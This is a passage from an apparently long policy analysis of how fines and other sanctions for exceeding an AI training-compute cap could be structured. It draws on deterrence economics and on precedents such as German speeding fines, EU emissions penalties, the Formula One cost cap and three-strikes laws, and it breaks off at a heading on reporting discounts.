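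For a run well above the cap, measurement errors cancel out on average under a constant rate. Suppose a run uses twice the cap, and the regulator is equally likely to measure it at 1.4 or 2.6 times the cap. The fine is then either $240 million or $960 million, which averages to the correct amount, $600 million. Under the stepped schedule, the fine would be $440 million or $2,100 million. The average of $1,270 million is almost three times the correct fine under that schedule, because the higher estimate falls on the next step.

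Measurement errors raise the average fine for a run at the cap, because a developer can be fined when the estimate is too high but gets no refund when it is too low. If a run is exactly at the cap and its measured size is equally likely to be 30% too high or 30% too low, the fine under the constant rate is either $180 million or nothing, so complying costs $90 million on average. A cautious developer would stop at about 77% of the cap, where even a 30% overestimate would not produce a fine. Under the flat fine of $2,100 million, training up to the cap would cost $1,050 million on average, which would give the developer a much stronger reason to stay below it.

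The regulator can allow for error by dividing its estimate by 1.3 before it calculates the overrun. No compliant developer would then pay a fine, provided the estimates were within 30% of the truth. But a correctly measured run at twice the cap would count as only 1.54 times the cap. The fine would drop to about $323 million, too little to cancel the gain, so the rate would have to rise to about $750 million per 10^26 FLOP. Overruns of up to 30% would usually go unpunished, so a legislature that wanted to keep actual runs below 10^26 FLOP would have to set the legal cap at about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

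Polinsky and Shavell give a formula for how much mistakes weaken a fine. Let p be the chance that the authorities examine an offender, ε_A the chance that they then wrongly clear someone who broke the law, and ε_C the chance that they wrongly penalise someone who obeyed it. A fine of f deters an offence only if the gain is less than

p(1 − ε_A − ε_C)f.

If a regulator examined every run, missed 30% of breaches and wrongly found a breach in 10% of compliant runs, a $100 million fine would deter no more than a $60 million fine that it always imposed correctly. Under a graduated schedule, applying these error rates to every breach would understate how much errors weaken deterrence for small breaches and overstate it for large ones, because the regulator is unlikely to mistake a run at ten times the cap for a lawful one.

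Judges and juries may also respond to the size of the penalty. Andreoni's *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) argues that if courts convict only when they have no reasonable doubt, a heavier penalty makes conviction less likely. Using the maximum penalty for every offence may then encourage crime, and the best fines rise with the severity of the offence. Becker had acknowledged that juries resist extreme punishments, but he treated the penalty and the chance of conviction as separate choices for the state, whereas in Andreoni's model the penalty partly determines the chance of conviction.

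For a 10% overrun, the flat fine of $2.1 billion would stop deterring the developer if its chance of having to pay fell below about 1.4%. For the chance to fall that low, the court would have to be very reluctant to impose the fine. However, a 10% overrun is well within the margin of error, so the court could avoid imposing the fine by accepting the developer's lower estimate. It would have less reason to do so if the fine were $60 million.

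Andreoni's argument applies most directly to criminal trials. The penalties in California and New York are civil. American civil courts usually ask only whether a violation is more likely than not, so the effect should be weaker there, though a judge with discretion can still reduce a fine that seems excessive.

### When a jump in the penalty can be best

Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, shows that the best penalty for a crime can jump even when the harm rises smoothly. In his model, society minimises

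S = n(p)[h + f(p, c) + c].

Here p is the expected penalty. Rasmusen holds the chance of conviction fixed, so p stands for the penalty itself. The number of crimes, n, falls as p rises. Each crime does harm h, the court spends c on avoiding mistakes, and f is the cost of the false convictions that still occur. A heavier penalty prevents crimes, but it also makes each false conviction worse.

He then works through an example in which a small penalty deters some crimes, a moderate one deters hardly any more, and a severe one deters almost all of them. When the harm from each crime rises from 15 to 16, the best penalty jumps from 3.20 to 21.91, and by his formula the number of crimes falls from about 66 to about four. The best mild penalty at a harm of 16 would be 3.29, but its total social cost is 2,162, compared with 2,125 for the severe penalty.

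One of his interpretations is that offenders fall into two main groups. A low penalty deters the casual ones, but only a very high one deters the serious ones. Penalties between those levels add to the cost of mistakes and deter few more people. Developers might divide similarly into those that exceed a cap through poor planning and those that have decided to build a much larger model. A drafter who expected this split could charge a moderate rate near the cap and add a large sum at a size that no developer could reach by accident.

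Such a notch belongs well beyond the margin of error. If the regulator's measurement is off by at most 30%, a run measured at twice the cap must have used at least 1.54 times the cap, so no compliant developer could owe the extra sum by mistake. A notch there would also help where the gain jumps. Under the constant rate, the developer that gained an extra $500 million from overtaking its rivals at twice the cap would expect a profit of $400 million at that size. Adding $850 million to every fine from twice the cap upward would turn this into an expected loss of $25 million. However, the notch would stay at twice the cap, while the jump in the gain moves whenever a rival releases a model.

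Rasmusen's model omits marginal deterrence because it treats each crime as independent. He argues in a footnote that jumps in the penalty would very likely remain if offenders could switch between crimes, since marginal deterrence is a reason to make penalties rise more steeply. But he does not prove this, and he says only that jumps are possible, depending on who the potential offenders are. For compute, nobody knows how many developers are casual or serious, so his result supports allowing a jump where there is evidence for one, but does not show where to put it.

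### How German drivers respond to stepped fines

Speeding fines provide evidence on whether people respond to notches. *Bunching on the Autobahn* (Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel, 2017) studied drivers in Germany, where fines jump at set speeds. Before 2009, driving 20 km/h over the limit outside towns cost €30. At 21 km/h over, the fine was €63.50 and the driver received a penalty point toward losing the licence.

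The researchers examined 154,970 speeding tickets from stretches of motorway with a limit of 100 km/h. Police issued them in 2005 and 2006 and between January 2009 and March 2010, after measuring the speeds of about six million vehicles. The researchers also used about 290,000 speed readings from single-lane roads, where the equipment monitored traffic but did not lead to fines, and surveyed about 1,000 people with driving licences.

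If drivers respond to notches, more of them should travel at or just below the speeds where the fine jumps. Traxler and colleagues found 36% more tickets than a smooth distribution would predict at 25 km/h over the limit, and 42% more at 30 km/h over. They found no bunching at 40, 50 or 60 km/h over. On the single-lane roads, they found a smaller excess of 17% at 15 km/h over the limit, and none at the limit itself.

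Drivers knew the schedule fairly well. About half of those surveyed correctly identified the speeds at which penalties increased. Among those who admitted to speeding, 85% said they would stay slightly below one of these speeds. Hitting the intended speed is harder, because speedometers are inaccurate and many drivers misunderstand the 3% that police subtract from each reading. Drivers who think a speed camera is unlikely also have little reason to slow down to avoid a higher penalty.

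In February 2009 Germany raised the fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit and left the lower fines unchanged. The share of vehicles above that speed fell from 3.0% to 2.3%. Among tickets close to the notch at 20 km/h over, the share at or just below it rose by about five percentage points. This is what the incremental test predicts, since some drivers still broke the limit but by less. Because this evidence compares two periods, other changes may have contributed.

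For a compute cap, the most important difference between AI companies and drivers is how closely they attend to the penalty schedule. Traxler and colleagues compared the stepped German schedule with one that rises smoothly with speed. The smooth schedule gives better incentives to drivers who understand it, but some may stop paying attention because it is more complicated. By the paper's rough calculation, the smooth schedule is better if it causes no more than 12 percent of all drivers to stop paying attention. A company planning a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars will have lawyers read the penalty clause, so a legislature risks little by choosing a smooth schedule over a stepped one.

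A developer can also control the size of its run much more precisely than a driver can control speed, so runs should cluster just below notches more reliably than drivers' speeds do. If several runs ended at 1.99 times the cap, a regulator would have good evidence that the notch at twice the cap was deterring runs of that size or larger, and that the constant penalty below the notch was encouraging larger breaches.

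The lack of bunching at high speeds suggests that graduated fines may do little to limit the largest breaches. The fastest drivers may have expected not to be caught, or cared little about another €100 when they already faced a driving ban. A developer planning to train at ten times the cap, and confident of hiding it, would also ignore the exact fine. The motorway data cannot show how common such developers would be, because the data cover millions of small, repeated choices, while a compute regulator might see only a handful of decisions in a decade.

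### Charges for cars and carbon emissions

The European Union's limits on carbon dioxide from new cars are closer to a compute cap in one respect, because a small number of large manufacturers must plan for them years ahead. Each manufacturer has a target for the average emissions of the cars it sells in a year. If it exceeds the target, it pays a premium for each gram per kilometre over, multiplied by the number of new cars it registered.

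From 2012 to 2018, the premium per car was €5 for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. Since 2019 it has been €95 for every gram.

| Excess over the target | Premium per car, 2012–2018 | Premium per car since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g/km | €5 | €95 |
| 2 g/km | €20 | €190 |
| 3 g/km | €45 | €285 |
| 4 g/km | €140 | €380 |

Under the earlier schedule, the rate rose with the overrun, so manufacturers had time to adapt and paid little for near misses. A manufacturer that registered a million cars at 2 g/km over its target would have owed €20 million in 2018 and €190 million in 2019. The change made small breaches much more expensive but kept the same penalty for each gram beyond the third. It therefore strengthened the compliance test and left the incremental test for large breaches unchanged.

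Average emissions from new cars rose slightly in 2019, the first year of the constant rate, and then fell by about 12% in 2020, when stricter targets began to apply. The timing suggests that the targets mattered more than the shape of the premium, because most manufacturers already met the old targets. Governments were also subsidising electric cars in 2020, so we cannot attribute the whole fall to the penalty.

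Many manufacturers expected to miss the still stricter 2025 target, and the EU responded by letting them average their emissions over 2025 to 2027. A compute regulator could face the same pressure if a few important companies were about to owe billions. Averaging would also weaken a compute cap more than it weakens an emissions target. Selling cleaner cars next year makes up for this year's extra emissions, but a smaller training run next year doesn't remove a model that already exists.

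The EU's emissions trading system uses a constant rate too. Power stations, factories and airlines must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. An operator that falls short pays €100 for each tonne not covered by an allowance, an amount that has risen with inflation since 2013. It must also hand over the missing allowances the following year, and the authorities publish its name.

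The second obligation makes the penalty effective at any carbon price. If an allowance costs €80, an operator that fails to buy one does not save €80, because it must still buy the allowance later. It pays €100 only to delay the purchase by a year. Operators responsible for more than 99% of emissions have typically handed over enough allowances.

A compute regulator could not expect the same result from the rate alone. Operators in the trading system report verified emissions every year, so those that fall short are almost certain to pay the penalty, and they can always buy the allowances they lack. A developer could not buy permission to exceed a cap that applied to each model. The trading system does show that authorities can apply a fixed penalty per unit across thousands of sites and announce it long before anyone breaks the rule.

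### The EPA's penalty matrices

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses tables to calculate the penalties it seeks. The table in its 1990 policy for hazardous waste has one axis for the potential for harm and another for how far the company departed from the requirement. Each axis has three levels (major, moderate and minor), and the nine cells run from $100–$499 for a violation that is minor on both axes to $20,000–$25,000 for one that is major on both. The EPA has since raised the amounts for inflation.

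Officials choose a figure within the cell and adjust it for factors such as good faith. They then add any economic benefit the company gained by breaking the rule. For each level of harm, the three ranges meet end to end, so officials who can't decide whether a departure was minor or moderate can choose a figure near the boundary and avoid most of the jump in the penalty. A drafter who wants stepped penalties for a compute cap could use ranges in the same way.

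A penalty matrix would let the regulator separate the size of an overrun from other things that make it worse. One axis could show the FLOP over the cap and the other the model's measured ability to do dangerous work. But three levels would be too few for overruns that range from 10% to 900%. As with any stepped penalty, a developer could also go further over the cap within a level without facing a larger penalty.

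The EPA's separate charge for economic benefit is more useful. Most violations it covers save the company money on equipment or staff, which officials can estimate from prices. A larger training run mainly brings extra revenue, which is much harder to estimate. Companies also commit hazardous-waste violations often enough for the EPA to compare cases and keep its penalties consistent. A regulator that handled one overrun every few years would have to write its penalty table without that experience.

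### Formula One's cost cap

Formula One has limited each team's annual spending since 2021. The limit applies to around ten well-advised competitors, who gain an advantage by exceeding it, and the governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), measures every overspend in money. In these respects, Formula One is a closer parallel to a compute cap than motorways or carbon markets are.

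The penalties combine one notch with wide discretion. Under the FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026), an overspend of less than 2% is minor, and the panel judging the case must impose a fine and any appropriate minor sporting penalty, such as a reprimand or less testing. At 2% or more the overspend is material, and the panel must also deduct points from the team's championship total and can exclude the team from the championship. The rules set no amounts for the fines. Until recently the line between minor and material was 5%.

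Red Bull's 2021 overspend was the first major case. The team exceeded the cap of about £118 million by £1,864,000, or 1.6%, according to the settlement printed in Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty*. It paid a $7 million fine, roughly three times the overspend, and lost 10% of its allowance for wind-tunnel and computer-simulated aerodynamic testing for a year. According to the settlement, the team had cooperated, the rules were new and complex, and there was no evidence of bad faith.

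The size of Red Bull's overspend depended on what counted. The team had reported costs well below the cap, but the FIA found £5,607,000 of costs that the team had wrongly left out or adjusted, including catering, bonuses and the use of stock. If the team had applied a tax credit correctly, it would have exceeded the cap by only £432,652, or 0.37%. A developer could have the same kind of dispute about whether synthetic data counts towards its training total, and a much larger fine could depend on the answer.

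In November 2026 the FIA settled a similar case with Williams, which had exceeded the 2025 cap by £627,000, or 0.48%. Formula 1's *FIA confirm Williams’ minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach* reports a fine, without giving the amount, and a 1.5% cut in aerodynamic testing for a year. A team could not have worked out its likely penalty from the two cases, because the rate appears to rise only if the tax credit is ignored. Red Bull's official overspend was about three times as large as Williams's in percentage terms, and its testing cut was almost seven times as large, but with the credit its overspend would have been smaller than Williams's.

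Large overspends have been rare. The FIA found that no team exceeded the cap in 2024, although one made a procedural mistake, and only Williams exceeded it in 2025. The threat of losing championship points may have kept teams well below the notch. They may also have had no wish to go further, since both settlements treated the overspend as unintended.

The record is therefore better evidence that a cap on an input can work among a few sophisticated rivals than that this penalty schedule limits deliberate breaches. Teams send the FIA full accounts every year, and the FIA took eight months to review the 2025 accounts. A jump in the penalty at a 2% overrun is possible when spending is audited, but it would be useless for training compute while honest estimates can be off by 30%.

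The FIA also has more power over its competitors than most regulators have over the companies they regulate. A team that pays a fine late automatically loses the right to compete until it has paid, and it has no rival championship of the same standing to join. An AI developer that owed $5,400 million might be unable to pay, or might move its next training run to another country.

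## What to do when the highest penalty is too low

At the constant rate, the fine for a run at ten times the cap would be $5,400 million, but a regulator may be unable to impose or collect that much. Once a fine reaches its ceiling, which is the highest penalty the law allows or the violator can pay, making the breach larger doesn't increase the fine. A drafter who can't raise the ceiling can reduce the fines for smaller breaches, put more effort into catching large ones, or add sanctions other than fines.

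### Where ceilings come from

Many laws set a maximum fine, such as the EU's 3% of turnover, but a developer's assets also limit what it can pay. Polinsky and Shavell point out that someone whose assets are worth less than the harm they might do will be underdeterred by fines, even if the authorities always catch them. A start-up that has spent $1 billion of its investors' money on a training run may have a valuable model but little cash when the fine falls due. Its shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a fine of $5 billion worries them no more than one just large enough to bankrupt the company. A legislature could ease this problem by requiring a deposit or insurance before training starts.

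Courts may also refuse to enforce a fine that is out of proportion to the offence. The US Constitution's Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) the Supreme Court would not let the government keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare when leaving the country. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also rules out disproportionate penalties. These limits matter most for small breaches, since a court is more likely to object to a $600 million fine for exceeding the threshold by 10% than to the same fine for a training run at ten times the threshold.

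### Lowering the fine for smaller breaches

Let C be the ceiling and p the chance of paying. No schedule of fines can make a breach of size b unprofitable unless

g(b) < pC,

and none can persuade a developer to stop at a smaller size a unless

g(b) − g(a) < pC.

The second condition is easier to meet, so a ceiling too low to stop a developer from breaching the cap may still be high enough to limit the breach. With the $600 million ceiling used earlier and a one-half chance that the developer pays it, the expected penalty pC is $300 million.

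The developer in the running example is Developer A. Developers B and C gain as much as A from the two smaller breaches but less from the largest. The table compares a flat fine of $600 million with graduated fines of $80 million, $180 million and $600 million for runs at 1.1, 2 and 10 times the cap. Each cell gives the results for those three runs in order, in millions of dollars.

| Developer | Assumed gains | Net results under the flat fine | Net results under the graduated fines |
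|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 200, 1,000 | −270, −100, +700 | −10, +110, +700 |
| B | 30, 200, 400 | −270, −100, +100 | −10, +110, +100 |
| C | 30, 200, 250 | −270, −100, −50 | −10, +110, −50 |

Under the flat fine, Developer B trains at ten times the cap. Under the graduated fines, it gains slightly more by training at twice the cap, so it chooses the smaller breach. Developer C stays within the cap under the flat fine, but the graduated fines give it a reason to train at twice the cap.

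No fine for the twofold breach gives the right result for both developers. The fine must be below $200 million to draw Developer B away from the largest run, but at least $400 million to keep Developer C within the cap. The regulator can't tell the two apart by their gains from the twofold breach, because both gain the same amount.

Developer A trains at ten times the cap however the regulator sets the smaller fines, because the extra gain is larger than the whole range of expected penalties. Even if the twofold breach carried no penalty, Developer A would make $200 million from it, compared with $700 million from the tenfold breach.

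Whether to lower the fine therefore depends on how many developers resemble B and how many resemble C. Each developer like B that moves to the smaller breach reduces the total overrun by 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and each developer like C that stops complying adds 10^26. If harm is proportional to the overrun, the lower fine is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than eight developers like C for each one like B. But if each doubling of compute adds the same amount of harm, the limit is only about 2.3, because going from twice to ten times the cap is about 2.3 doublings. A legislature that cared mainly about how many developers obey the law would keep the flat fine.

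### Why the best policy may tolerate minor breaches

Mookherjee and Png study this problem with a continuous range of acts and offenders. In their model, the authorities detect every act at the same rate and don't know what any particular offender stands to gain.

To make an offender choose a less harmful act, the authorities must raise the penalty for the act the offender would otherwise have chosen and for every more harmful act. The maximum penalty limits how far they can do this. If penalties start to rise at the smallest offences, there is less room below the maximum to raise them further for serious ones. Mookherjee and Png would therefore leave very minor acts unpunished and, for more harmful acts, have the expected penalty rise more slowly than the harm at first.

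Suppose Developer D gains $30 million, $160 million and $320 million from the three breaches. Under the flat $600 million fine, it makes $20 million at ten times the cap and loses money on the smaller breaches. If the law ignored overruns of up to 10%, Developer D would make $30 million from the smallest breach, so it would stop there. But every other developer could then use 10% more compute too, unless the legislature lowered the legal cap to make up for it.

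Crinò and colleagues give a worked version of the model in which harm equals the size of the act, a, and gains level off as the act grows. The best policy leads an offender of type t to choose

a(t) = √(γ(t + c/w)).

The variable t runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the offender gains from crime, γ sets how quickly gains level off, c is the cost of monitoring, and w is the highest penalty. If the authorities knew each offender's t, the best act would be √(γt). The extra term, c/w, reflects the harm they must accept because monitoring is expensive and penalties are limited. The largest act that goes unpunished is √(γc/w), so cutting the highest penalty to a quarter doubles the size of that act.

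They also explain what happens if monitoring becomes more expensive. Suppose there are three acts, of high, moderate and low severity, and the most severe already carries the maximum penalty. To save money, the authorities monitor less and legalise the least severe act. Because detection is less likely, some people who would have committed the moderate act now prefer the severe one. The authorities can't raise the penalty for the severe act, so they have to reduce the penalty for the moderate one.

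This reasoning counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which Stigler rejected. If a legislature gives no weight to a developer's profit from breaking the law, the t under the square root disappears and the best act is √(γc/w) for everyone. The law would then tolerate overruns up to that size, because monitoring still costs money, and impose the maximum fine on anything larger, with no graduated penalties in between. This result depends on the example's assumption that offenders are spread evenly between low and high gains. If fewer offenders have high gains, a rising schedule can be best again.

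### Directing detection at large breaches

Shavell showed that the case for lower fines for small breaches is weaker if the regulator can make large breaches more likely to be punished. That case requires what Wilde (1992), in *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence*, calls "jointness" in the cost of enforcement, meaning the same spending helps to catch both kinds of offender.

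A regulator that can direct its effort at larger breaches can avoid the choice between Developers B and C. Suppose it keeps the flat $600 million fine but raises the chance that a developer pays it for a tenfold breach from 0.5 to 0.7. Developer B would then expect to lose $20 million on that breach, so it would comply, and Developer C would have no new reason to break the cap. This works only if the chance is above two-thirds, and no increase would deter Developer A.

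The extra inspectors cost money, and a regulator can't always get more when it needs them. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, study an inspectorate with fixed resources, so the more people break the law, the less likely each offender is to be investigated.

In the basic model, two people choose between no crime, moderate crime and severe crime, and the authority can investigate only one of them. It sees a rough signal of what each has done and investigates whoever appears to have committed the worse crime. Only an investigation can lead to a penalty.

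Suppose two developers each have Developer B's gains, and the smallest breach is not an option. Assume that a developer's chance of being investigated is 0.5 if both make the same choice, 0.6 if it is one step above its rival, 0.7 if it is two steps above, and 0.4 if it is one step below. The table shows a developer's expected payoff from each breach, in millions of dollars. The payoff from compliance is always zero.

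| Rival's choice | Twice the cap, $600 million fine | Twice the cap, $180 million fine | Ten times the cap, $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | −160 | +92 | −20 |
| Twice the cap | −100 | +110 | +40 |
| Ten times the cap | −40 | +128 | +100 |

If every breach carries a $600 million fine, each developer complies if it expects the other to comply, and trains at ten times the cap if it expects the other to do so, so either outcome can last. Reducing the fine for training at twice the cap to $180 million makes that breach each developer's best choice whatever its rival does. The reduction helps if both would otherwise have trained at ten times the cap, but it leads both to breach the cap if they would otherwise have complied.

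Bond and Hagerty prove a more general version. When everyone expects widespread crime, some reduction in the penalty for moderate offences always lowers the crime level. When everyone expects little crime, reducing that penalty initially raises the crime level if the authority's signals are poor enough.

In the high-crime case, a milder penalty for the moderate offence can work even if nobody ends up committing that offence. Take two developers with Developer D's gains, both training at ten times the cap and expecting to make $20 million. If the regulator cuts the fine for the twofold breach to $340 million, either of them can make $24 million by dropping to twice the cap, because its rival is now the more likely target. The rival would lose money by staying at ten times the cap, so it returns to compliance. The developer at twice the cap is then the likely target, so it does better to comply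 too.

Bond and Hagerty also find that adding inspectors can make severe crime more likely. A severe offender among moderate ones already stands out, so extra investigations raise the risk proportionately more for moderate offenders, and the moderate offence loses some of its advantage over the severe one. This happens in the low-crime case when signals are precise, and the extra inspectors also make full compliance more likely. Better signals reduce crime in that case without this side effect. A compute regulator with money to spend might therefore gain more from reliable running totals of chip use than from a larger audit staff.

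### Which case fits AI developers

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that international governance could focus on the five to ten largest companies, and expects only a few to be capable of the most advanced training runs, once or twice a year each. Even if the true number of runs is several times higher, a well-funded regulator could examine all of them, which a tax office with millions of returns can't do. In the example above, if the regulator could penalise both developers, a tenfold breach would cost each of them $600 million for a gain of $400 million, and the high-crime outcome would disappear.

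Enforcement capacity is more likely to run short in court. Suing one of the world's richest companies could occupy a state attorney general's technical staff for years, and suing four at once might be impossible. If a leading developer openly breaks the cap, its rivals may do the same, both because they expect the regulator to be overstretched and because they fear losing customers. Bond and Hagerty's model includes only the first reason, so it may understate how quickly breaches would spread.

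If most developers comply with a new cap, the situation looks more like the low-crime case, which favours keeping the fine for moderate breaches high. The regulator could try to lower that fine later if breaches spread, but developers who expected this would have a reason to break the law together. Funding the regulator to pursue several large cases at once is a better protection, because it makes the high-crime outcome less likely without tempting developers who now comply to breach the cap.

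### What happened when three-strikes laws flattened penalties

Between 1993 and 1995, 24 American states passed or strengthened "three strikes" laws, which give very long prison terms to people with repeated serious convictions. For someone with two strikes, the penalty for a third violent crime could approach the penalty for murder. This makes the laws a test of how offenders behave when a cap on penalties leaves little difference between the punishments for a serious crime and a worse one.

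Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, expected some robbers and other offenders to kill victims and witnesses who might identify them. They estimated that even one extra homicide per thousand violent crimes would raise homicides by about 17%, enough to show up in the statistics.

They compared crime rates in all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, controlling for age, employment, income, prison population and other factors. The laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run, or about 1,400 extra deaths a year across the 24 states, and 23–29% more in the long run. Other violent crime rose by only 1–2%, so a general rise in crime does not explain the result.

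The details fit the theory less well. Homicide was already rising faster in the three-strikes states before the laws took effect, by 3.2% between 1992 and 1993 compared with 0.9% elsewhere. Marvell and Moody controlled for state trends and still found a much larger change once the laws were in force. But few states used the laws much, so in most of them the theory holds only if offenders feared a law that courts hardly applied. California had sentenced 4,468 people by July 1998, but Nevada had sentenced only 164, and most other states probably had very few cases.

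The estimated effects were also smallest in California and Georgia, which had the harshest laws. Marvell and Moody suggest that deterrence and longer imprisonment may have offset the extra killings there. But if flatter penalties cause murders, the effect should be clearest in the states that flattened penalties most.

Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis (2004), in *"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy*, examined 188 large cities from 1980 to 2000 and also found that three-strikes laws were associated with higher homicide rates. UPI (2002) reported their estimates as 13–14% higher in the short term and 16–24% higher in the long term. Because these cities are in the same states and faced the same laws at the same time, the study shares many of the first study's weaknesses.

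Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, has a better comparison group. Under California's three-strikes law, a third strike carried a sentence of at least 25 years to life for any felony, violent or not, but only certain "triggering" offences started the count. Someone convicted of burglary and then theft had two strikes, while someone convicted of theft and then burglary had one, because only burglary was a triggering offence. Iyengar compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order, before and after the law took effect, using the records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999.

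The law reduced reoffending by about 20% among people facing a second strike and 28% among those facing a third. Among third-strike offenders who did commit another crime, the probability that the crime was violent rose by 9 percentage points. Robbery and rape made up a larger share of the new offences, and burglary and theft made up a smaller share. Murder did not increase. Iyengar attributes this to the death penalty, which still set premeditated murder apart from other crimes. Her result is also consistent with Marvell and Moody's very small estimate for California.

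She acknowledges that the law may simply have deterred thieves more than violent offenders, which would raise the share of crimes that were violent without anyone switching to a worse crime. About three-quarters of the fall in crime came from non-violent offenders. She found some signs of switching, such as more rapes and assaults during burglaries and thefts, but could not separate the two effects.

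A second strike doubled the sentence for every felony, so the ratios between sentences stayed the same and the gap in years between lesser and greater crimes widened. Yet the violent share of crimes rose by about 4 percentage points in this group too. Flatter penalties can't fully explain this rise unless offenders care much less about the tenth year in prison than about the first.

Iyengar estimates that the three-strikes law prevented 74,000 violent crimes a year and caused 21,000 others by pushing offenders toward more serious offences, so violent crime fell overall. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2007) compared people convicted of a strikeable offence with people tried for one but convicted of something lesser, and found that the law reduced felony arrests by 17–20% among people with two strikes. A severe flat penalty can prevent more harm by deterring offences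 than it causes by making the remaining ones worse. The same could be true of a flat $600 million fine if most developers resembled Developer C.

California's three-strikes law reduced crime there partly by pushing it into neighbouring states. Among people who reoffended, the share who did so in another state rose by 6 percentage points for second-strike offenders and 8.5 points for third-strike offenders. Developers facing a severe penalty in one place could similarly move a training run elsewhere.

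The homicide studies concern a more serious crime that offenders commit to avoid being caught. The nearest equivalent for a developer is destroying training logs or lying to inspectors. If a modest overrun already carries the maximum fine, the developer faces no additional fine for hiding it. A drafter who cannot raise the maximum should therefore reserve a heavier penalty for concealment, even if that means a lower fine for the overrun.

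### Sentences in states with a higher ceiling

Crinò and colleagues compared prisoners in American states that have the death penalty, and so a higher maximum penalty, with prisoners in states that don't. Sentences in death-penalty states were at least 19% longer for the same type of crime, or about 2.4 years longer for the average prisoner. They also rose more steeply with the seriousness of the offence. The average sentence for the highest of the 43 offence levels in the federal sentencing guidelines was 32 times as long as for the lowest in death-penalty states, and 25 times as long in the others.

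A higher maximum penalty gives legislators more room to vary penalties between offences, but states that keep the death penalty may simply favour harsh punishment for every serious crime. Crinò and colleagues note that states choose the parts of an enforcement system together, so the correlations are not causal. When they looked only at crimes committed for money or other advantage, the closest to a compute overrun, the difference linked to the death penalty fell to about 9% and was no longer statistically significant.

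### Sanctions other than fines

If fines can't rise any further, the regulator can turn to non-monetary sanctions, such as closing a laboratory or imprisoning a manager. A fine mostly moves money from the developer to the state, whereas these sanctions destroy something of value and cost the state money to enforce. Polinsky and Shavell therefore treat them as a greater loss to society. They also show that this loss can fall to zero if the law punishes only those at fault and the threat is strong enough, because everyone then obeys and no one is punished. This assumes that courts can identify fault. A regulator enforcing a compute cap therefore has reason to use fines first and save other sanctions for overruns that are clearly deliberate or careless, and well outside measurement error.

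A suspension of training is the easiest of these sanctions to graduate, because the regulator can choose the number of days. Suppose a suspension costs the developer $5 million a day in delayed products. To deter Developer A from the tenfold breach, the total penalty must exceed $2,000 million. The fine accounts for $600 million of that, so the suspension has to last more than 280 days.

The regulator could also make the suspension as long as the lead the developer gained from the overrun, which is about 25 days at 1.1 times the cap, six months at twice the cap and 20 months at ten times the cap. At $5 million a day, these suspensions would cost roughly $125 million, $910 million and $3,000 million. If each had a one-half chance of being imposed, they would pass both the compliance test and the incremental test for Developer A without any fine.

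That result depends on what else the developer can do with its chips. If it could earn $3 million a day by renting them out during the suspension, the net cost would fall to $2 million a day, and all three breaches would be profitable again. A suspension would also stop lawful training, including work on safety, and leave customers with fewer suppliers. The regulator would face pressure to end the suspension early, especially if the government relied on the developer's models.

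Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on following the rules. A government could enforce this through a small number of companies, since many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms. Under his proposal, regulators would also halt training runs that break the rules and sanction laboratories and data centres according to their culpability. Data centre companies would be penalised if they knowingly helped a developer exceed the cap.

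A complete loss of access would act like a flat fine. The regulator could instead reduce the developer's allowance by the size of the overrun, much as Formula One cuts a team's aerodynamic testing. After a 10% overrun, the developer's next model could use at most 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A twofold breach would use up the allowance for one model, and a tenfold breach the allowances for nine. The regulator would have to enforce the reduction for years, and developers might buy extra chips before a breach in case they lost access later. Limits on new chips also would not affect the chips a developer already owns.

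Personal liability can help when the company can't pay, because the people who approved the run may still have money or careers to lose. An executive who owns 1% of Developer A would gain $10 million from the tenfold breach. If the chance of punishment is one-half, a personal penalty would outweigh that gain if it were as bad for the executive as losing more than $20 million. That is far less than the $2,000 million needed to deter the company. The company could cancel the effect of a personal fine by reimbursing the executive, so the law would have to forbid reimbursement. The company can't serve a prison term or a ban on managing an AI company for the executive, and a court can vary the length of either with the size of the overrun.

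Prison is expensive, and prosecutors would have to prove who made the decision and what that person knew. Managers might respond by putting less in writing, which would make overruns harder to measure. Engineers might hesitate to admit a miscount if they thought they could go to prison for it. The law could limit these effects by excluding honest mistakes and reserving the longest terms for people who order a large overrun or falsify the records of one.

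A court could also order the developer to delete the model. Deletion would remove much of the gain from the breach, but it is hard to match to the breach's severity because the developer either keeps the model or loses it.

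## Setting rules for stopping, reporting and repeat breaches

A developer doesn't always choose the size of a breach before training starts. A large run takes weeks or months, and partway through the developer may find that it is already over the cap, because it miscounted or a later stage used more compute than planned. The penalty clause then has to give the developer a reason to stop and, if possible, to tell the regulator.

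### Stopping an unfinished run

Suppose the developer in the running example notices the overrun at 1.1 times the cap. Continuing to twice the cap would bring in another $170 million, and a flat fine, as before, gives it no reason to stop. Under the constant rate of $600 million per 10^26 FLOP, continuing would also add $270 million to the expected penalty, so the developer would lose $100 million.

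An abrupt stop may cost the developer more than this suggests. Developers usually plan a run so that the adjustments to the model's parameters become smaller towards the end, so a model stopped midway can be worse than one from a run planned to be that short. If this loss of quality cost the developer more than $100 million, the developer would continue the run even under the constant rate.

Saved copies of the model reduce this loss. The developer can go back to a copy made at, say, 95% of the cap and use the remaining 5% to finish training properly. But the law has to state that compute used after that copy was made no longer counts towards the model's total, because otherwise the added training would make the overrun larger.

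### How large a discount for reporting can be

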